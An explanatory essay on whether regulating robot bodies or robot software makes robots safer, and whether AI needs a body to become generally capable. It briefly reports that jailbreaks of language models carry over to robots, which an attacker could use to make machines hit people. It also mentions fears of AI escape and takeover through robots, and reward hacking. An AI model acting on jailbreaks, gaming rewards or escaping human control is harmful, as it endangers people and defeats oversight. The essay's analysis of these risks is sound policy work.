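# Regulating robot bodies or robot software: which makes robots safer?

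## What would it mean to regulate a robot's body rather than its software?

Robot regulation consists of the laws, technical standards and trade rules that govern programmable machines which move themselves or move objects. A government can try to make these machines safer by restricting their bodies, with limits on a robot's weight, speed, force or shape, or on how many a company may sell. Or it can restrict the software that drives the body, by requiring tests, monitoring and access controls, or by limiting how much the machine may do without a person's direction. The choice mattered little when the typical robot was a factory arm that repeated one programmed job, because an inspector who knew the arm and its program could predict what it would do. It matters more now because companies are building robots with legs, arms and hands that could physically do many jobs, and are fitting them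 with software that takes instructions in ordinary language.

### The parts of a robot and the layers of its control

*The Two Axes of Robot Classification* (2026), a guide for people who draft laws by the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, includes a useful inventory of a robot's physical parts. Every powered joint in an arm or leg contains an actuator. Its electric motor spins fast but with little force, a set of gears called the reducer lowers the speed and increases the turning force (torque), and a bearing carries the load of the limb beyond. Many actuators also have a brake that closes when the power fails, so that an arm stays where it was. Brakes help a two-legged robot much less, because it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance.

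The arm ends in an end effector, a tool such as a gripper, welding torch or paint sprayer. Sensors include encoders, which measure the position of each joint, and cameras and laser rangefinders, which detect objects and obstacles. Most legged robots also have accelerometers and gyroscopes for balance. Touch sensors are still experimental and rare outside expensive robot hands.

The remaining part is the controller, the onboard computer. A traditional industrial robot has a closed controller that accepts programs in the maker's own language. A robot usually needs graphics processors to run large neural networks. However, only the fastest layer of control has to run on board. The slower work of choosing what to do next could in theory run in a distant data centre, so capping a robot's onboard computing would not by itself prevent an advanced AI model from directing it.

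The control system is the software and firmware that determine how a robot moves and acts, and it has three layers. If someone tells a robot to load the dishwasher, action planning splits the task into actions: pick up the bowl, carry it to the machine, set it in the lower rack, go back for the cup. This layer also determines which objects the robot touches and in what order. Motion planning splits each action into motions. To pick up the bowl, the robot reaches for it, closes its gripper and lifts, adjusting if the bowl slides. Motion control carries out each motion by sending a stream of commands to the joints, where a small computer for each motor converts them into exact electric currents.

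*Helix Loads the Dishwasher*, a post by the American humanoid robot maker Figure, lists what makes loading a dishwasher difficult: dishes come in cluttered stacks, some have to pass from one hand to the other, slippery or fragile ones need fingertip precision, the racks allow only centimetres of error, and no two loads are alike. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen in four minutes and 61 separate actions. Figure states that no person intervened. At one point the robot closed a drawer with its hip while both its hands were full.

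The software behind that demonstration has three levels. System 2 interprets the scene and the instruction, and sequences behaviours such as "walk to the dishwasher and open it". System 1 reads the cameras, touch sensors and joint states, and sets a target for every joint 200 times a second. System 0, a small network of 10 million parameters, turns those targets into actuator commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced. Figure trained System 0 in simulation on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement, and reports that it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

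These levels correspond roughly to action planning, motion planning and motion control, although Figure does not use those names. The lowest level is not an exact match, because System 0 adjusts posture as contacts change, which the Foundation defines as part of motion planning. A law that depended on the exact border between two layers might be hard to apply to learned systems like this one. Figure's claims are about its own demonstration, and the company gives no success rate over repeated trials.

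### Robot foundation models

Helix is a robot foundation model, a large neural network trained on varied data that turns images and instructions into robot movements for many tasks. The older method was to write separate controllers for walking and grasping and join them, so the robot walked, stopped, steadied itself, reached, grasped and walked again. With a foundation model, engineers train one system and reuse it; Helix had folded laundry and rearranged packages before it loaded dishes. A common design is the vision-language-action model. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025) explain in *Embodied AI* that it treats control as predicting the next token. Much as a chatbot predicts the next fragment of text from the text so far, the model predicts the next fragment of a movement command from images and words.

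According to *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, start-ups and established AI companies began spending billions of dollars on such models in late 2023, with much of the effort going into collecting thousands of hours of robot data. The essay leaves open whether the technology is as mature as the companies' plans for home robots imply. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) say that many practical problems remain, but they think it plausible that a generally capable robot will appear in the near future.

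Regulators can now tell less from a robot's body about what it will do. The body still sets limits, since a robot without hands cannot load a dishwasher under any software. Within those limits, the robot's behaviour depends on its model, which the maker can replace after the sale. Vermeer and colleagues base their whole case on this point. They fear that a single software update could make millions of robots already in homes and workplaces serve an enemy.

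### Two axes, and three things a rule can cover

The Foundation for American Innovation proposes to classify robots along two independent axes: form factor, meaning physical type, and level of autonomy. Some robots only manipulate things, like the jointed arm in a car plant or the 3D printer whose head slides along rails. Others only travel. Wheels are the simplest and most energy-efficient way to move, but they need fairly flat floors. Four legs cope with rough ground, and two legs suit places built for people. A robot that can both travel and manipulate things is a mobile manipulator, and a humanoid is a mobile manipulator with two legs and two arms. Some people also call two-armed robots on wheels humanoids.

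The Foundation excludes cars, aerial drones and watercraft from its definition of a robot because it expects other laws to cover them. Vermeer and colleagues count autonomous cars and drones as robots. This difference affects how to read their argument, because their most detailed scenario, an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, involves drones, driverless vehicles and locomotives at least as much as machines with mechanical arms.

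Level of autonomy depends on how many of the three layers of control the machine performs for itself.

| Level | Who plans the motions | Who plans the actions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-autonomous | A person, in advance or by remote control | A person | A scripted factory arm; a humanoid that an operator steers from another room |
| Low autonomy | The control system | A person, who fixes the possible sequences beforehand | A wheeled warehouse robot that steers round obstacles |
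| High autonomy | The control system | The control system | A robot that receives only the instruction "load the dishwasher" |

Autonomy in this scheme is a property of the software, so the same humanoid can move from the top row to the bottom row from one day to the next with no visible change. The Foundation concludes that a bill about autonomy can cover one of three things: deployed robots that are running highly autonomous software; hardware capable of running such software, whatever is on it now; or the software alone.

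If a warehouse buys a humanoid robot and has an employee steer it remotely, a rule for robots as deployed does not apply, because a person is planning every motion. A rule for capable hardware applies from the day of purchase. A rule for software places duties on the company that wrote the model, even if no robot ever runs it. If the manufacturer later sends an update that makes the humanoid plan its own work, the rule for deployed robots starts to apply, but the machine looks the same as before and the regulator may not find out. The rule for capable hardware avoids this problem, but if action planning can run in a data centre, nearly any robot with enough joints and a network connection is arguably "capable".

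Unlike all of these, limits on a robot's mass, speed, torque or shape hold whatever software it runs or could run. That is their main attraction, but it also makes them blunt, because they restrict a carefully tested robot as much as a recklessly built one.

### The harms at stake

Perlo and colleagues sort the dangers of robots with advanced AI into physical, informational, economic and social risks. Some physical harm is deliberate. Researchers have shown that commercially available four-legged robots and driving assistants inherit language models' vulnerability to "jailbreaks", inputs that lead a model to ignore its safeguards, and an attacker could use one to make a machine run into people. Physical harm can also be accidental, as when a humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table, or a group of robots gets stuck and runs someone over while freeing itself. Alt, Burns-Mill and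 Nelson add cases in which the robot doesn't hit anyone, such as when it hands a knife to a toddler or an automated laboratory makes and releases a toxic compound. They argue that existing safety standards miss this indirect harm because they cover only immediate harm on impact.

The informational risks are loss of privacy and the spread of falsehood. A household robot carries cameras and microphones from room to room, while a security camera watches one spot. The robot may also misidentify an object and act on the mistake. Perlo and colleagues list the economic risks as job losses, a widening gap between those who own robots and those who do not, and the concentration of power in the owners' hands, which they think could in the extreme help someone carry out a coup. The social risks are discrimination, unclear liability (for example, over who pays when a robotic surgeon removes a healthy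 organ), decisions that nobody can explain, emotional dependence on machines, and wider changes such as an authoritarian government using robots for surveillance and force.

The authors concede that these categories overlap, and that a sceptic could describe many of the risks as ordinary language-model risks. They answer that a body makes some of them immediate and irreversible. They also reviewed American, British and EU policy and found hardly any framework for the economic risks or for emotional attachment, but much more developed rules on physical safety and privacy.

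Limits on a robot's body reduce some of these harms much more than others. A lighter, weaker robot hits less hard, but it can hand over the knife just as easily, and its cameras record just as much. Capping the number of robots might slow job losses, but capping their strength would do so only in heavy work.

### How many robots there are

Humanoids are at the centre of the current debate, and nearly all of them come from China. At a briefing on 19 October 2026, Wei Wei, an official of China's industry ministry, said that production had passed 40,000 by the end of June, across more than 400 models, and that he expected the year's total to exceed 100,000 (Zhang Jiaqi, 2026, *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year*). Global Times (2026) gives the 40,000 as the output of the first half of 2026 alone.

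China's dominance in humanoid robot shipments seems secure, but the total is uncertain by a factor of two. An industry report covered in Global Times' *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (2026) agrees with the ministry and puts China's share of world shipments at 97 percent. Xinhua's *IPO, athletic feats and mass deployment show China's robot momentum* (2026), published a week later, cites industry data that also put China's share at just over 97 percent, but put world shipments in the same six months at about 19,100, less than half the first report's total for China alone. Perhaps the two counts differ over which machines qualify as humanoid, for example whether wheeled ones do.

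Humanoids are also still a small part of robotics. China made 12,800 of them in 2025, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies the country, compared with an annual output of 556,000 industrial robots, most of them fixed, single-purpose machines. The humanoids went mainly to training centres, research laboratories, logistics and manufacturing. Those in factories were reportedly about half as efficient as human workers.

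The South China Morning Post's *China fast tracks humanoid robots and embodied AI industry under nationwide programme* (2026) describes an official push to have 10,000 units deployed by the end of 2026, a tenth of the year's expected production. A government that acts now would therefore be setting rules mostly for robots that do not exist yet. Some governments have begun to act. China will require export licences for certain legged robots from 29 December 2026, and members of the US Congress have introduced bills on humanoids.

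### Three answers

Vermeer and colleagues at RAND, the best-established advocates of limiting robots' bodies, would cap speed, range of motion and torque for some uses. An elder-care robot, for example, could not grip hard enough to injure the person it lifts. They also want makers to build specialised machines and justify each added capability, including the number of joints and the power of the onboard computer. They argue that a hijacked robot can do only what its body allows, and that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner is much less dangerous than a hacked humanoid.

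Their list of options also includes software rules, such as a ban on artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task a human can) in robot controllers and a ban on wireless signals from unauthorised sources. They admit that almost every restriction on capability has an economic cost, and that compliance would be hard to verify across many machines. Perlo and colleagues favour a different remedy, but agree that short battery life, limited onboard processing and restricted movement already reduce risk somewhat, though engineers may overcome these limits.

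Christopher Butler (2025) proposes a more sweeping restriction in *Why Embodied AI Is the Red Line We Cannot Cross*, an essay on his own website. He calls for an international treaty that would ban AI from having robot bodies or operating aircraft, ships, road vehicles or public infrastructure. He worries that people could not contain a superintelligent system once it could move about and copy itself.

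In *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is*, the companion essay to the Foundation's classification, Alden and Michael (2026) urge lawmakers to "Regulate autonomy, not anatomy." They argue that lawmakers who write about humanoids are usually worried about something else, such as remote access or data theft, and use the human shape as a stand-in for it. A two-armed robot on wheels has the same weaknesses as one on legs, but a definition that mentions legs may not cover it. New body types will also keep appearing, so a law tied to today's shapes would soon be out of date. This is a strong argument against using shape as a proxy for autonomy or poor security. It has less force against limits on speed or torque meant to soften collisions, because there the physical property is itself the danger.

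**Regulators could approve the whole machine for a particular use.** Perlo and colleagues want national bodies to require that robots with advanced AI pass safety evaluations before the public may use them. Each system would come with a document stating how its developers trained it, how it performed on safety tests and in which settings it is meant to work. The law could then confine it to those settings. A children's toy and a driverless limousine would face different tests. The regulator would judge body and software together, which suits dangers that arise from the combination. The scheme depends on safety tests, but Perlo and colleagues report that few benchmarks for such robots are available and that it is unclear which agency would run them. They agree with the RAND paper, which they cite, that risk depends on context, so the two sides are closer than their main proposals suggest.

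All three proposals aim to prevent harm by robots. Someone might also want to limit robot bodies to slow the development of general AI, but web searches found no such proposal. They may have missed one in a research paper or news report. Butler comes closest, but his aim is to keep humans in control of whatever AI exists. The essay *Understanding and tracking developments in robotics* treats robots as a condition for an AI takeover. It argues that an AI system that still needs people to maintain its hardware would endanger itself by harming them. It recommends following progress in robotics closely.

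The gap is a little surprising, because the premise for such a plan is popular in China. In *China's Embodied AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) show that Chinese officials and prominent scientists regard AI that learns through a body as a route to general intelligence. If those officials and scientists are right, limiting robots would also limit AI research. Hannas and colleagues draw nearly the opposite lesson, advising the United States and its allies to monitor and test China's claims and to consider approaches beyond ever larger language models.

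## Does AI need a body to become generally capable?

The Chinese officials and scientists whom Hannas and colleagues describe treat learning through a body as a route to general intelligence, which is a version of the embodiment hypothesis. *The Development of Embodied Cognition* (Smith and Gasser, 2005) defines the hypothesis as the idea that intelligence emerges from an agent's interaction with an environment, as a result of sensing and moving. People use the name for three claims of very different strength. The necessity claim is that no system can become generally intelligent without a body. The efficiency claim is that a body makes some abilities, such as predicting how objects fall and slide, easier to learn. The spillover claim is that researchers who struggle to make robots work will invent methods that improve AI of every kind.

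These claims matter to anyone who hopes to slow general AI by restricting robots. If the necessity claim is true, a complete ban on robots would prevent AI from becoming generally capable. If only the efficiency claim is true, a ban would make progress take more resources. If only the spillover claim is true, a ban would remove one of many sources of ideas.

All three are about how a system acquires its abilities. If "generally capable" includes physical work, AI needs a body for that, but it is much less clear that AI needs one to understand the physical world, or anything else.

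### Brooks's argument from meaning

The roboticist Rodney Brooks made the classic case for embodiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His paper *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991) was a reaction to robots such as Shakey, which the research institute SRI built in the late 1960s. Shakey sensed its surroundings, built a model of them, planned a route through the model and then moved. Such robots used the largest computers available and worked in specially simplified rooms where almost nothing else moved, but they were still extremely slow and spent most of their computing on perception and modelling. Brooks's own robots relied on repeated sensor readings instead of a model. He reports that the first, Allen, did better than an earlier Stanford robot at comparable tasks with much less computation, even allowing for their different sensors.

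Brooks gives two reasons why embodiment is critical. One is that building a physical robot tests assumptions that a researcher can leave unchecked in simulation, such as that the simulated camera is realistic enough and that small errors of movement won't matter. Brooks observes that many problems that look important on paper, typically puzzles that seem to need symbolic reasoning, rarely come up in physical systems, while perception and action turn out to be major difficulties.

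His other reason is about meaning. A program that defines "cup" as a kind of vessel, "vessel" as a kind of container, and so on through an encyclopaedia only connects words to more words. A robot that has picked up cups can connect the word to something outside the language, and Brooks thinks that only this kind of physical grounding ends the regress. He writes that an agent has only random symbols unless it continually perceives the world and participates in it. He also argues that perception and movement are a necessary basis for higher intellect, because they took far longer to evolve than the activities people usually call intelligent.

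The inference from evolution is weak, and Brooks himself gives the reason elsewhere in the paper. He says that the human brain's organisation is sufficient for intelligence but that nobody knows whether it is necessary, and he warns against assuming that either his approach or the traditional one is necessary. The same caution applies to bodies. Evolution produced intelligence in animals that had to find food and avoid being eaten, so every early example would have had a body whether or not intelligence requires one.

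### What AI does without a body

Brooks also recounts an earlier version of the claim that AI needs a body, and this version has since had a fairly clear test. In a paper written in about 1948, Alan Turing considered which kinds of intelligence a machine might acquire. He thought a machine would need a body for some of them, such as learning languages, which he judged to depend too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible. He recommended games and codebreaking instead, because they need little contact with the outside world.

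AI without a body has done best in language. Large language models learned it mainly from text, and they now also write software and solve research-level problems in mathematics. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, whose essay launched the robot safety laboratory Convergent Robotics, take embodiment seriously, but they write that digital AI already automates knowledge work in every sector of the economy. They also cite evidence that language models contain world models (internal representations of how things are arranged and change) and can do high-level planning for robots. A model's symbols are not random if it can work out the order in which a robot should clear a table without ever having touched a cup.

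A defender of Brooks can reply that these models get their grounding secondhand. People with bodies wrote the text, and their experience of weight, heat and distance left patterns in it that a model can learn. This is probably right, but it doesn't support the claim that matters for regulation, that the AI itself needs a body. It requires only that the writers had bodies, and limits on robots would not remove the text they have already written.

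*Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, accepts his aim of studying complete agents in real environments but denies that robotics is either necessary or sufficient for it. An operating system or a database is a real environment too, and experiments there need less money, effort and expertise. This proposal has held up well, since AI agents now practise on computers, where they can run a command, read the error message and try again. They act and observe the consequences, as Brooks wanted, but without robot bodies.

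Whether an agent in an operating system counts as embodied depends on the definition. *From Machine Learning to Robotics* (Roy, Posner and colleagues, 2021) defines embodied intelligence as a purposeful exchange of energy and information with a physical environment, which can be simulated as long as it enforces physical constraints. By this definition, the agent in an operating system has no body, but a simulated robot does. AI could therefore need a body to learn general capabilities without needing a physical robot.

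AI might still need a body to gain some of the abilities it lacks. *The Case for Physical AI Safety*, the essay that launched the nonprofit Physical AI Safety Institute, says that language models still have difficulty acting reliably on their own in complex tasks or in tasks with little training data. The lack of a body might explain this weakness, but so could a shortage of data, poor memory or training on tasks that are too short. The essay provides no way to tell these explanations apart, and it describes its suggestion that embodiment might be a route to general intelligence as speculative.

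### Babies, kittens and the cost of learning

The efficiency claim has better evidence, most of it from animals and children. Smith and Gasser argue that starting as a baby in a physical, social and linguistic world is crucial to humans' flexible and inventive intelligence. One plausible mechanism is that babies create opportunities to learn through their own actions. Developmental psychologists showed infants aged five to eight months simple drawings of objects and tested what they expected the unseen sides to look like. An infant's ability to sit steadily predicted those expectations better than age did. The researchers think this is because babies who can sit steadily have both hands free to turn objects round and look at the back.

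In the best-known experiment on this question, from 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair could walk, and a mechanism transmitted its movements to the other, which rode along, so that both received equivalent visual stimulation. Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", an apparatus with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked distinguished the two sides, but the kittens that had ridden showed no evidence of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that an animal must produce its own movements to develop normal visual skills.

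*Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020) describes the research around this result. In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested whether riding in the carousel had made the passengers reluctant to move. They let each kitten see with one eye while it walked and with the other while it rode. The same kitten later passed the cliff test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which a general reluctance to move would not explain.

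Held's team found something similar in human adults who looked through prisms that shifted the scene sideways. People learned to correct for the shift if they walked around, but not if they moved in a wheelchair, whether an experimenter pushed it or they controlled it themselves. Controlling the movement was therefore not enough. Held proposed that the feedback had to come from the skill that was adapting, in this case walking.

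Other laboratories had trouble repeating these findings. Several found no significant difference between active and passive movement in adults, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. By the late 1970s, psychologists who studied adaptation in adults had largely concluded that self-produced movement helps but is not essential. The kitten study was particularly hard to replicate. In 1988 Walk and colleagues, who suspected that the passive kittens had been bored, gave some passive kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Kittens that paid more attention to their surroundings could tell depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but no such inducement could not.

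Bermejo and colleagues think the question is still open, because Walk's kittens were passive only in Held's sense: they could still move their heads and choose what to watch. "Active" and "passive" are matters of degree, which may be one reason the results varied so much. They also distinguish three roles that self-produced movement might play in perceptual learning: it may help the learning, be causally required for it, or be part of the learning itself. Held believed it was required. The replications fit the helping role better, at least if "movement" means walking.

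The kitten experiment is limited evidence about whether AI needs a body. Both kittens had bodies, so it compared two kinds of experience rather than testing what happens without a body. It also measured a visual skill used for moving around, which is much narrower than general intelligence. If attention made the difference, software may be able to supply it without a body, because a program can choose which image to examine next.

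### How a body can replace computation

Robotics offers a different argument for the efficiency claim. In *The Implications of Embodiment for Behavior and Cognition*, Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) argue that a well-designed body does some of the work that people credit to the brain, and they think the slogan "intelligence requires a body" misses this more interesting point. Their clearest example is the passive dynamic walker, a pair of mechanical legs with no motor, sensor or computer. It walks down a gentle slope because its leg lengths, weights and foot shapes make the legs swing like pendulums.

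Engineers later added small motors to passive walkers so that they could walk on level ground. Hoffmann and Pfeifer report a comparison of cost of transport, which is the mechanical work the motors do divided by the machine's weight times the distance travelled. A walker from Cornell University scored 0.055, and humans score about 0.05. Honda's humanoid Asimo, which calculated and enforced the path of every joint, scored 1.6, nearly 30 times as much as the Cornell machine. But Asimo could climb stairs and walk uphill and downhill, while the original passive walker can only walk down a slope.

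A body also organises the information that reaches the brain. When an insect pushes backwards with one leg, its body moves forward and the joints of its other legs on the ground bend or stretch. Sensors in those joints detect the change, so the legs stay coordinated without a central controller. Hoffmann and Pfeifer argue more generally that coordinating sensing with movement creates regularities in sensory input, which make it easier to learn from.

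These are good reasons to expect a robot to learn physical skills more easily when its body suits the task, but not to expect it to get better at law or algebra. (The next section covers how much the humanoid shape in particular helps.) Hoffmann and Pfeifer extend their case from walking and grasping to sorting objects into categories, but say they stop short of planning, abstract reasoning and language. They only sketch how the approach might extend to those abilities, through an animal's internal picture of its own body and its predictions of what its movements will do.

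### Does robot data improve other abilities?

Alt and colleagues go further than Hoffmann and Pfeifer. They argue that if a body does make intuitive physics easier to learn, then training models on large amounts of real-world data, or by trial and error in a robot, could cause a sudden jump in capability. Skills learned on physical tasks might then improve performance on non-physical ones. A plan to slow general AI by limiting robots would depend on this transfer, for which there is very little direct evidence.

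Alt and colleagues say that language models lack spatial reasoning and intuitive physics, even when their training includes images. Robot data might correct this weakness, but its record is mixed. Alt and colleagues also report that models trained on large and varied robot datasets fail at manipulation tasks not seen in training, and do worse with new objects, instructions and surroundings. If a body were a shortcut to general understanding of the physical world, one would expect these models to handle unfamiliar objects better.

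They treat π0.5, a model from the American company Physical Intelligence, as a partial exception because it can work in kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. They attribute its success largely to the training mixture, 97.6 percent of which consisted of data from different robots, web images, questions about images and hand-written labels for subtasks. At most 2.4 percent came from the kind of robot and task the developers were targeting. So π0.5 is good evidence that other data can help a robot, which is the reverse of what would support the efficiency claim.

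Researchers could test the claim directly by making three copies of one trained model. They would continue training the first on data from physical robots, the second on the same amount of simulated robot data, and the third on ordinary video and text, using equal computing power for each. All three would then take the same tests of spatial puzzles, physical prediction and mathematics, without a robot. If the first copy scored clearly higher than the others, physical experience would be providing something that simulation, video and text lack. If the first two tied and both beat the third, acting would matter but a physical body would not.

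Comparisons of this kind seem to be rare, and Alt and colleagues cite none. The nearest evidence in *The Case for Physical AI Safety* concerns whether robot training erases what a model already knows. In one popular method, developers start with a model trained on images and text and pick out the least-used entries in its vocabulary. They then retrain it on recordings of people steering a robot by remote control, so that those entries come to stand for movements. This could in principle overwrite earlier learning. When Alt and colleagues examined the internal workings of such models, they found that representations of meaning survived and were associated with reasoning about behaviour. Robot training therefore does not necessarily wipe out earlier knowledge. Whether it improves a model's abilities outside robotics is still open, and it could just as plausibly harm them.

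Alt and colleagues say they would change their minds if they saw evidence that strong sensorimotor skills and an understanding of the physical world can emerge purely from text. This test suits their purpose of deciding whether robot models need their own safety methods. It is too strict for judging whether AI needs a robot body, because a model that learned physics from video or simulation would fail the test even though it learned without a body.

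### Simulation, video and learned world models

Simulation is the most direct substitute for a physical body. A physics program calculates how a virtual robot's limbs, the floor and nearby objects push on one another, and a learning system practises controlling the robot. Virtual robots don't break, and thousands can practise at once. Engineers then copy the trained network to a physical machine and hope that the simulated friction, masses and delays are close enough to the real ones. Figure trained the software layer that balances its humanoid this way, by having it imitate recordings of human movement, so part of the experience came from human bodies.

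Handling objects is harder to simulate than balance, since a wet sponge or a tangled cable is difficult to model accurately. There has still been progress. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* reports that robot foundation models typically succeed in about 80 to 90 percent of attempts on controlled benchmarks, though it expects failures to be more common outside the laboratory. One of the 2026 papers it cites for that range, *MolmoB0T*, credits large-scale simulation with enabling a robot to handle objects without prior practice on the task. But Alt and colleagues say that nobody can yet generate realistic artificial training situations on a large scale, and that this is holding back robotics as a whole. Brooks's argument about meaning has lost most of its force, but his warning about testing still holds, because a developer who trains a robot in simulation needs a physical one to find out what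 the simulation left out.

Video costs less than robots or simulators because people have already recorded so much of it. A model that learns to predict the missing or upcoming parts of a video has to pick up some regularities of the physical world, for instance that a ball that rolls behind a sofa usually comes out at the other end. But the footage does not record how hard anyone pushed, or what would have happened if they had pushed harder. A model trained on video is in roughly the position of the kitten that rode in the carousel, which could see its surroundings but could not control its movement through them. Held's interpretation of his experiment implies that this should be a serious handicap, while Walk's implies that it need not be, provided that something directs the model to the informative parts of the video.

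A learned world model is an attempt to get the benefits of action without most of the drawbacks. Developers train a neural network to predict what will follow from a given situation and action. A second system can then try out actions inside the network's predictions, much as it would in a simulator, except that the rules come from data instead of a programmer. Some networks predict every pixel of the next image. Others, as Alt and colleagues note, predict only a compressed description of it, so they can ignore details such as wallpaper patterns.

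World models still need some recordings that pair actions with their results, and for fine handling, most of these recordings have to come from robots or from people wearing sensors. The models' errors also add up when each prediction builds on the last. So world models reduce the physical experience a system needs but don't eliminate it, at least for manipulation. Investors seem to expect them to have uses well beyond robots. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* lists robotics as only one of several applications for World Labs, which builds world models and has raised about $1.23 billion.

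### Robotics as a source of methods

In 2021, Roy and colleagues published the most careful statement of the spillover claim, which does not depend on what machines learn from having bodies. The group of 20 researchers, which includes the machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, objects to treating robots as one more application of machine learning and calls embodied intelligence "a key driver" of the whole field.

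Roy and colleagues base their argument on the ways robots break the usual assumptions of machine learning. Most learning methods assume that the examples a system meets in use resemble those it trained on and are independent of one another. A robot's examples come in sequence from one place, and they can change abruptly when it enters another room. Its mistakes can also be permanent, since a fall downstairs may damage it too badly to keep learning. People keep giving it new goals, and it has to choose actions that help it learn, such as lifting a box to find out whether it is full. Roy and colleagues suggest that this loop between acting and inferring may be what allows a system to predict the effects of its actions, whereas ordinary training only matches inputs to outputs.

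*The Case for Physical AI Safety* adds an economic argument. Robot data is scarce and mistakes are expensive, but the reward for success is the automation of millions of jobs. The paper compares this with how limited access to advanced chips pushed some developers to train language models more efficiently. By its count, companies had raised more than $18.7 billion by mid-2026 for robot foundation models and the humanoids that run them. This much investment could well produce better methods for continual learning, the ability to keep learning after deployment without forgetting, which current language models do poorly.

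So far, robotics has mostly borrowed from other areas of AI. It changed quickly when engineers brought in models built for language and images, and today's robot foundation models are usually adaptations of those. Ideas sometimes come from robotics too. Alt and colleagues trace the concept of reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted, to early work on reinforcement learning for robots. But most of the pressures that Roy and colleagues list now apply to software agents as well. An agent that manages a company's computers for a month also faces changing conditions and new instructions, and it can make mistakes that it can't undo. Its developers have commercial reasons to solve continual learning that don't depend on robotics.

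### What limits on robots would do to general AI

A limit on bodies would slow general AI only if bodies supplied something that developers could not get from text, software environments, simulation, video or recordings of people. Abstract reasoning and mathematics don't seem to depend on anything like that. Physical intuition may partly depend on it today, but less so as the substitutes improve. What bodies supply would also have to be what AI still lacks to become generally capable. For example, a robot's sense of how much force a jar lid needs helps it open jars, but nobody has shown that it helps with anything else.

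The limit would then have to cut off that supply of data, and most of the limits under discussion would not. If a government capped the mass, speed and joint torque of robots, a light, slow arm could still collect data on how cups tip over and towels fold. The cap would remove very little information, mainly about heavy loads and fast movement. A ban on the humanoid shape would leave developers free to collect data with arms on wheels. A cap on the number of robots would do more, because a small fleet produces less data. *The Case for Physical AI Safety* describes the industry's bet as a "data flywheel", in which robots at work produce the data that improves the next model.

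Even a cap on the number of robots would fail if it covered only products. If a country banned the sale of humanoids to households but exempted research, a company could still keep 500 of them in a warehouse fitted out with mock kitchens and pay people to steer them. It would lose the variety of real homes but little else. This is close to current practice in China, where training centres and research laboratories are among the main users of humanoids. A rule meant to slow general AI would have to cover training centres and laboratories first, in every country with a serious AI industry.

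Developers would also adapt. If a shortage of chips led them to train models more efficiently, a shortage of robots might lead them to build better simulators and world models. To prevent that, a government would have to regulate simulation, which means regulating software.

The case for such limits would be stronger if a controlled comparison like the one above found that data from physical robots greatly improved performance on unrelated tasks and simulated data did not. That result would support limits on how many robots a developer may use for training and how much data it may collect from them, but it would give no reason to make robots lighter or weaker.

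## Does the shape of the body matter, and is the humanoid shape special?

A ban on humanoids would leave companies free to build wheeled robots with arms, so its effect depends on what they would lose by switching. They could lose a lot if the human shape made physical skills easier to learn, or if skills learned in one body were useless in another. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly in simulation.

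### How a body does part of the work of control

Hoffmann and Pfeifer use the term "morphological computation" for cases in which a body's shape and materials do work that people usually attribute to the brain or the controller. Their main example is the passive dynamic walker, a motorless machine that walks down a slope. While one leg swings forward, the rest of the machine tips over the planted foot like an upside-down pendulum and rocks from side to side. The natural rhythms of these swings set the walker's speed and stride. The original machine, which Tad McGeer described in 1990, had four legs to keep it from falling sideways. A two-legged version from 2001 has each arm fixed to the opposite leg, and the counter-swing of the arms keeps it balanced.

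Some machines of this type can recover from a small disturbance without detecting it. Their gait is a repeating cycle, and if a bump pushes them slightly off it, the mechanics bring their next steps back towards it. Hoffmann and Pfeifer illustrate this with a simulated one-legged hopping robot whose only motor swings the hip at a fixed rhythm. When the ground level changes suddenly, the hops become irregular and then settle down, although the robot has no sensor to detect the change and the motor's commands stay the same.

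Powered walkers built on this principle need very little control. The Cornell and Delft university walkers sense only whether a foot has touched the ground, and their only motor commands are on and off signals once per step. These walkers are less versatile because engineers have to tune their bodies to a narrow range of conditions.

The same trade-off applies to hands. Hoffmann and Pfeifer describe a robotic hand with elastic tendons and soft fingertips that receives a single command, "close", and moulds itself to whatever it is holding. Another gripper has no fingers, only a bag of loose grains, such as ground coffee, that flows around an object when the robot presses down on it. A pump then removes the air, which jams the grains together so that the bag grips the object. This gripper needs no sensors and can hold objects of many shapes, but it could not use scissors properly. A robot can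 therefore pick up many kinds of objects without human-like hands, but it may need more human-like ones to use human tools.

### Do some bodies make learning easier?

*Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest early experiment on this question. A computer evolved simulated bodies, each with a round head and up to ten cylindrical limbs joined by motors. Each body started with an untrained neural network, which had 5 million steps of trial and error to learn to control it. The program then repeatedly drew four bodies at random, copied the one that had performed best, and altered the copy, for instance by lengthening a limb or adding a pair of limbs. The copy inherited none of the original's learning. A typical run covered about 10 generations and 4,000 bodies.

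The bodies evolved in three environments of increasing difficulty: flat ground; ground with hills, steps and rubble; and the same rough ground with a box to push to a target. Gupta and colleagues took the ten best bodies from each environment and trained them from scratch on eight new tasks, such as crossing obstacles and pushing a box on a slope. Bodies from the box-pushing environment beat those from flat ground on seven of the eight. With a fifth of the practice, the gap grew, and bodies from both harder environments beat those from flat ground on every task. Since all the networks started untrained, the difference had to come from the bodies.

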